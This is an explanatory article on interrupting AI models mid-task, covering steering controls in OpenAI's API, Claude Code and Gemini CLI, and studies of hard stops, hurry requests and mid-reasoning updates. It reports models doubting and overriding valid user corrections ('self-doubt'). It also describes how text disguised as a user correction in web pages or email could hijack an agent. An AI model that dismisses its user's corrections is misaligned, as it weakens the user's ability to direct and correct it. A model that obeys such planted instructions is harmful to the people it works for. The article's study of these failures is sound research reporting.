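In November 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a way to correct a run while it is in progress. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* (2025) describes an "Update" button in the sidebar, aimed mainly at people using GPT-5 Pro or Deep Research, which can take minutes to answer. A user who realized during a run that a source was out of date could click the button and ask for 2024 data instead of 2022 data. TechRadar calls the adjustment immediate but gives no measurements.

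Developers can now build something similar into their own products with the GPT-6 models, though not with GPT-5.6 or earlier ones. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* sets out what happens to a correction:

1. The application sends the user's message over the connection it is already using, with the ID of the response in progress.
2. The API reports that it has accepted the message. Acceptance means "the input is queued, not that the model has acted on it".
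3. The server finishes the current output item, such as a message or a tool request, and any hosted tool (one that runs on OpenAI's side) that has already started.
4. The original response ends, marked as incomplete because of the steering, and the API starts a new response that includes the correction. If the original response happens to finish first, it counts as complete, and the new one can still follow.

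Steering doesn't rewrite text the application has already received, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. OpenAI gives no upper limit for the wait in the third step. If a long stretch of reasoning counts as one output item, a correction sent near its beginning has to wait until the reasoning ends. In the login example, the model reasons for 120 seconds before it first uses a tool, so a correction sent after 20 seconds could wait another 100 seconds.

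The wait can also depend on the application. When the model has requested a tool that the developer's software runs, or an action that needs approval, the user's correction stays in the queue until the application returns the result or the approval decision. OpenAI tells developers to continue their normal tool or approval process, but an application that did so automatically would run the tool before delivering the correction, even if the user was trying to prevent that action. The application could instead hold the call when a correction arrives and report to the model that the user had canceled it.

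A correction can also get lost if the connection drops, because the queue exists only on that connection. Developers therefore have to keep their own record of what the user typed and check afterwards whether the model received it. Token and tool limits apply to each response separately, so a run with one correction can use up to twice the limit the developer set.

### Claude Code and Gemini

Claude Code gives the user several ways to step in, with different effects. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a message sent with Enter joins a queue. If Claude is running tools, it gets the message as soon as they finish, within the same turn. The message stays gray until Claude starts responding to it.

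Ctrl+Enter sends the queued messages at once. But if Claude is running a shell command or other work that can move to the background, that work keeps running while Claude reads the message. If nothing can move, Claude Code interrupts the turn. (In some terminals, Ctrl+Enter arrives as plain Enter, and the message just joins the queue.)

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Esc stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Pressing Esc twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point, which is the closest thing to an undo button in any of these products.

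Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an experimental steering feature that is off by default. When it is on, any text the user types while the agent is working becomes a hint, according to Google's *Model steering (experimental)*. The software adds an instruction to reconsider the plan and change only the affected tasks. The agent receives the hint at the start of its "next turn", which apparently means its next step within the run. Meanwhile a small, fast model writes a one-sentence acknowledgment, so the user may read a reassuring reply before the model doing the work has received the message.

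| What the user does | When the model reads the message | What happens to a tool that is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Steers through OpenAI's API | After the current output item and any running hosted tools finish | It runs to the end |
| Presses Enter in Claude Code | When the running tool calls finish | It runs to the end |
| Presses Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code | Right away | It moves to the background and continues, or stops if it can't move |
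| Presses Esc in Claude Code | Once the turn has stopped | It stops |
| Types a hint in Gemini CLI | At the agent's next step | It presumably runs to the end |

### An email with the wrong prices

Suppose someone has asked an agent built on OpenAI's API to send customers a new price list. The times in this invented example count minutes and seconds from the request:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 | The agent emails the first customer, but attaches last year's prices. It then starts another tool. |
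| 2:00 | The user notices the mistake. |
| 2:10 | The user sends a correction, and the API accepts it. |
| 3:00 | The running tool finishes. A new response begins, and the model reads the correction. |

The correction takes effect 50 seconds after the API accepted it and 90 seconds after the email went out. Steering can't recall the email, so the model can at best write to the customer again with the right prices.

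The effect of the 50 seconds depends on what the tool is doing. If it is looking up addresses, the user loses only time. If it is emailing the old price list to everyone else, at one email every two seconds, another 25 customers receive it after the screen shows the correction as accepted.

In Claude Code, sending the correction with Enter would still lead to the same 25 emails. With Ctrl+Enter, Claude would read the correction at 2:10, but the mailing command would continue in the background until Claude or the user stopped it. Esc would end the command at 2:10, and none of the 25 customers would receive the wrong prices unless the command had already handed the whole list to a mail server. An interface that showed "accepted", "read by the model" and "tool stopped" as separate states would help people choose between these controls.

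### Stopping a model partway through its reasoning

Even a message that arrives promptly is useful only if the model can do something sensible with it. Wu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this, cutting each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the length it reached without interruption. If $i$ is the text they insert at fraction $X$ and $a'$ is the answer that follows, accuracy after an interruption is

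$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer. For a 20,000-token trace, $X = 0.3$ is the 6,000th token, which a model generating 100 tokens a second reaches after a minute.

The problems came from school arithmetic, two harder mathematics sets (one from the AIME, an American high school competition) and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The main results cover three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Magistral Small.

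For a hard stop, the researchers inserted a marker that closes the reasoning. Accuracy mostly rose the later they inserted it. When they grouped competition problems by the length of the full reasoning trace, a hard stop had almost no effect on the three main models' accuracy on the easiest problems. It lowered accuracy most on problems of medium difficulty, because models often failed the hardest ones even with unlimited time.

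After an early hard stop on a difficult problem, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. At $X = 0.3$, the answer was up to ten times as long as the one the same model gave after full reasoning. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers also started the answer in its required format. This made the mathematics answers shorter and less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the models reasoned in code comments. In one program, comments such as "So I'm stuck again" run for dozens of lines.

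A user who presses "answer now" still saves time in most cases. Suppose the answer to our 20,000-token problem is normally 400 tokens long. If the user interrupts at 30%, waiting for the normal finish would have taken another 144 seconds. An answer ten times the normal length takes 40 seconds, though the user expected about four.

A model forced to answer can also give a wrong answer and then contradict it. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had to answer an age puzzle immediately and gave 12. It then explained the puzzle step by step and reached the correct answer, 24. A user in a hurry might read only the first number, and software that extracts the first answer would take the wrong one.

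### Asking the model to hurry

A user can also ask the model to speed up without ending the reasoning. On easy problems, this shortened the traces from Qwen3 and gpt-oss while accuracy stayed about the same. Magistral's traces hardly got shorter. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they reflected on the request.

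On competition mathematics and programming, accuracy fell by as much as 30%, mainly because the model abandoned its reasoning almost as soon as it read the request. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and count a case as panic if the model stops reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space. People who labeled 50 examples agreed with that rule 90% of the time.

In one example, gpt-oss was asked for the probability that a lottery prize winner had won the grand prize. It had correctly calculated that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one wins the grand prize, so the answer was 1/115. It was double-checking the count when the request arrived. It then wrote that it had everything it needed, but made an error in the final division and gave the probability as 1/105.

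On the AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b panicked more often when the request came early, in about 30% of cases at $X = 0.3$ and under 5% at $X = 0.9$. In programming, the rate stayed between 5% and 8% regardless of when the request came. The larger gpt-oss-120b panicked more often, in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7% for gpt-oss-20b.

### Giving the model new information

The third kind of interruption most resembles a supervisor correcting an agent. Wu and colleagues altered problems to change their answers, then supplied the correction partway through. A question might first ask for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units. The update would change the sides to 8 units and ask for the largest perimeter. The researchers checked every example by hand, and their collection has 1,401 problems, according to the project's website. Models that never received the update almost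 never reached the right answer, so the models weren't just remembering answers to well-known problems.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the trace. Many of the errors involved "self-doubt", in which the model usually doubts the update. In one case, Qwen3-8B received a correction to a problem about coloring the edges of a grid. It considered whether the user had "made a mistake in the update", concluded that its earlier calculation seemed consistent, and answered 82 instead of the correct 371.

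These percentages are easy to mix up, since some measure lost accuracy and others measure shares of errors:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 times | Length of the answer after a hard stop at $X = 0.3$, compared with the answer after full reasoning |
| Up to 30% | Accuracy lost after a request to hurry, on the harder tasks |
| Over 90% | Share of the new errors after a request to hurry at $X = 0.3$ that came from panic |
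| About 80% | Share of the errors after an update at $X = 0.3$ that involved self-doubt |
| Up to 60% | Accuracy lost after an update late in the trace |

The figures for lost accuracy are worst cases across models and tasks. The 80% covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it isn't the share of all corrections that models reject, and gpt-oss showed very little self-doubt. GPT-5 sorted the runs, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. The figure for panic is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic.

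### A remedy that works on easy problems

To counter self-doubt, the researchers surrounded the update with sentences in the model's own voice, stating that the model had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss on school arithmetic and on the easier of the two harder mathematics sets. A paraphrase of the sentences worked about as well.

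On competition problems, the gap narrowed but didn't close, and Qwen3 stayed fragile in programming. One smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, still did worse when interrupted. Prompting for concise reasoning didn't remove any of the three failures either.

When the remedy works, it takes much less reasoning than starting over. In the programming tasks, gpt-oss never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the update came late. If a user stops a model 90% of the way through its reasoning and restarts it, the total is about 190%.

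The fix is dangerous, though, because the sentences describe a verification that the model hasn't done. In the experiment, the updates did come from the researchers. But an agent that reads web pages and email may find text disguised as a correction from the user, and a model that has learned to accept every such correction would be easy to hijack. Some doubt about new instructions is therefore useful. The product has to give the model a reliable way to tell the user's messages from everything else it reads, and the model has to trust the messages identified this way.

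### How far the results carry over

Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's limits. They tested models on mathematics and programming problems, with no tools and one scripted interruption at a time. Real users may interrupt repeatedly or vaguely, or give a wrong correction. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

As a substitute for interrupting a closed model, the researchers switched off GPT-5.4 Mini's built-in reasoning and asked it to write out its working in the answer. All three failures also appeared in this test, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves with its built-in reasoning on.

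Current products also deliver messages differently from the main experiments, which insert text into the middle of a trace. OpenAI's API waits for the current item to finish and then starts a new response. The closest variant tested ended the reasoning and put the update in a new user message. It did slightly worse than guided insertion and better than an update with no guidance. GPT-6 may handle such messages much better than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. Outside researchers could now test this without seeing the trace, because OpenAI's API accepts these messages.

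### What an early answer is worth

A newer study gives a more exact picture of what a user gets by stopping early. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped open-weight models after fixed numbers of tokens on multiple-choice questions. They read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to each option, which leaves no room for leakage. For Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test across many subjects with up to ten options per question, the results were:

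| Reasoning allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| No limit | 76.8% |

Most of the benefit came early, and the last stretch added almost nothing on average. Runs that finished before the limit kept their normal answers. The model often assigned a high probability to wrong early answers, so a user couldn't tell from its apparent confidence whether they had stopped it too soon.

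Carlon and colleagues also found that people who expect to interrupt should probably choose a lower effort setting at the start. When gpt-oss finished reasoning at low or medium effort, its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than when its high-effort reasoning was cut off at the same length. High effort was more accurate if the model had time to finish. Telling Qwen3-14B exactly where it would be stopped made no clear difference, but asking it to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points.

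### Correcting an agent that is using a website

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests interruptions on agents that click through websites, rather than on written problems, and includes three closed Claude models. Its benchmark has 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The agent starts with an incomplete or mistaken request. After 60% of the actions the agent would otherwise have taken, the user adds a requirement, revises a wrong one or retracts one.

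These are the results when the user adds a requirement, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | Succeeded without the update | Succeeded with it | Would have succeeded, but failed after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 1 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 3 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 5 of 19 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 2 of 14 |
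| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 5 of 14 |

Updates clearly helped every model, and most of the improvement came within ten actions. Zou and colleagues describe cases where an update ruined a successful run as rare, and they are rare as a share of all 165 tasks. As a share of the runs that would have succeeded, they made up 5% for Opus and 36% for Mistral, though the counts are very small and an agent may fail a second attempt by chance.

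The comparison can't show that Opus 4.5 mishandles 45% of interruptions, because the uninterrupted runs never received the missing information. Measuring the effect of the interruption itself would require runs in which the agent had the full request from the beginning, and some of those would have failed too. The updates were also fairly mild, since none made the agent's earlier progress useless. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5.

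An agent can mishandle an interruption when it has already changed something outside its own reasoning. In one example, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent didn't change the starting point on the map and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate before answering. In either run, a user who saw the agent acknowledge the message could easily assume that the agent had taken it into account.

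Resuming after an interruption may also be a separate skill. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of speech models on procedures such as scheduling a medical appointment. It scored whether the agent dealt with the interruption, resumed at the right step and avoided repeating what the caller had already heard. How well the models recovered was largely distinct from the abilities that another audio benchmark measures, so a generally better voice model won't necessarily be better at resuming.

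Training models to handle interruptions seems an obvious next step. Wu and colleagues suggest using simulated interruptions, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt, but they didn't try it. OpenAI limits steering to the GPT-6 family, which may be because it trained those models to accept corrections mid-run or because it changed the software around them. The reason isn't clear from its documentation.

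### Editing the reasoning itself

A user could also change a faulty step in the model's reasoning directly instead of sending a message. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for this called Hippo. It divides DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of short passages that appear one after another. Users can pause the tree, edit or delete a passage, or add one. When the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a budget, Hippo pauses and asks for it. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

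Sixteen people used Hippo and an ordinary editable trace to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when aging parents struggle with money. They rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with the ordinary trace. They rated their awareness of its assumptions at 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the ordinary trace. Their satisfaction with the final answer didn't differ reliably between the two.

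People rarely edited the reasoning as it appeared unless Hippo asked them a question. With the plain trace, only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." All 16 responded when Hippo asked. An early version of Hippo stopped at every passage, which demanded too much attention. Even with the final version, one participant took frequent questions as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

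This is decent evidence that people contribute more when the software points to a specific assumption, but much weaker evidence that they catch errors. Pang and colleagues write in their summary that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output, but the dilemmas had no correct answers and the researchers planted no mistakes. Hippo also appears to fetch the reasoning before it builds the tree. If so, participants were pausing only the display, after the model had finished reasoning.

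Other designs let the user edit only at a fixed point. In *Co-CoT* (2025), the model lists its reasoning steps and gives the user a chance to change any of them before it answers. If the user revises a step, the model regenerates the steps it affects. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a version on SafeWork-R1, a public platform in an invited trial. Users can edit the reasoning behind the latest answer, but that reasoning locks once they edit it or start another round, because a change to an older step could contradict everything that followed.

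All of these designs need a trace that people can read and change, so developers can't build them on Claude's or OpenAI's hidden reasoning. If the trace isn't faithful, a user could correct a step that had little to do with the answer.

### When a program does the interrupting

An agent that operates a computer can also go wrong because the screen changes while it is reasoning. It typically takes a screenshot, reasons for several seconds, clicks and then waits for a fixed time. If a dialog box opens between the screenshot and the click, the click may land on the wrong thing. A person watching might see this but would have only seconds to react.

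Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, give this job to a program called NightWatch. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters monitors a stream of ten frames a second. When the screen changes noticeably, it answers fixed questions, such as whether an error has appeared or whether the button the agent wants to press is still there. Simple rules then decide what to do:

- Interrupt. If something new appears while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and restarts the step with a fresh screenshot.
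- Void. If the target of a planned click has moved or disappeared, NightWatch discards the click before it happens.
- Wake. Once the screen has settled after an action, NightWatch lets the agent continue without waiting for a timer.

The rule for interrupting is that the highest probability among the relevant answers must reach a set threshold:

$$\max_{q \in S} p_q(t) \ge \tau$$

Here $S$ is the set of questions about new events, $p_q(t)$ is the small model's probability at time $t$ that event $q$ has occurred, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The small model never chooses the agent's actions.

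In one run, the agent decided to click a cyan square in a color-matching game. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and the squares rotated in that time, so the click would have hit an orange square. NightWatch discarded it, and the agent's next click was correct.

NightWatch reduced actions based on an outdated screen from 17.4% of steps to 8.3% on 100 ordinary desktop tasks, with a large model as the agent. Time spent outside reasoning fell by 33%, but total time fell by only 8% because reasoning takes up most of a run. The success rate was about the same (68.0% compared with 66.3%). Nearly all the gain came from waking the agent sooner, since NightWatch interrupted the agent's reasoning only about once every two tasks.

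Interruptions were more common on 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself, such as live dashboards and games. On these tasks, NightWatch raised success from 39.5% with an ordinary fixed wait to 44.2%. That could be luck, because a second implementation of the fixed wait scored 33.3%, and the gap between the two fixed waits is larger than NightWatch's gain. With a smaller model as the agent, success didn't change. The effect on individual clicks is more convincing. When Su and colleagues turned off the ability to void actions, the share aimed at something that had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

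NightWatch restarts the agent's reasoning but doesn't speed it up, so it can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can act. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses fast-changing surroundings with AgileThinker, a system that runs a quick reactive process alongside a slower planning one. AgileThinker did better than either process alone as the tasks became harder and the time pressure grew.

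Claude Code has an optional feature called "You should know", in which a side agent occasionally rereads the conversation and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff Claude made without mentioning it. The agent can only show the user a short note. Claude doesn't see the note unless the user passes it on, so the user still decides whether to interrupt.

NightWatch acts without human input, but it has information only about the screen. In the login example, the test file is where the agent expects it and no error appears, so nothing would prompt NightWatch to stop the edit.
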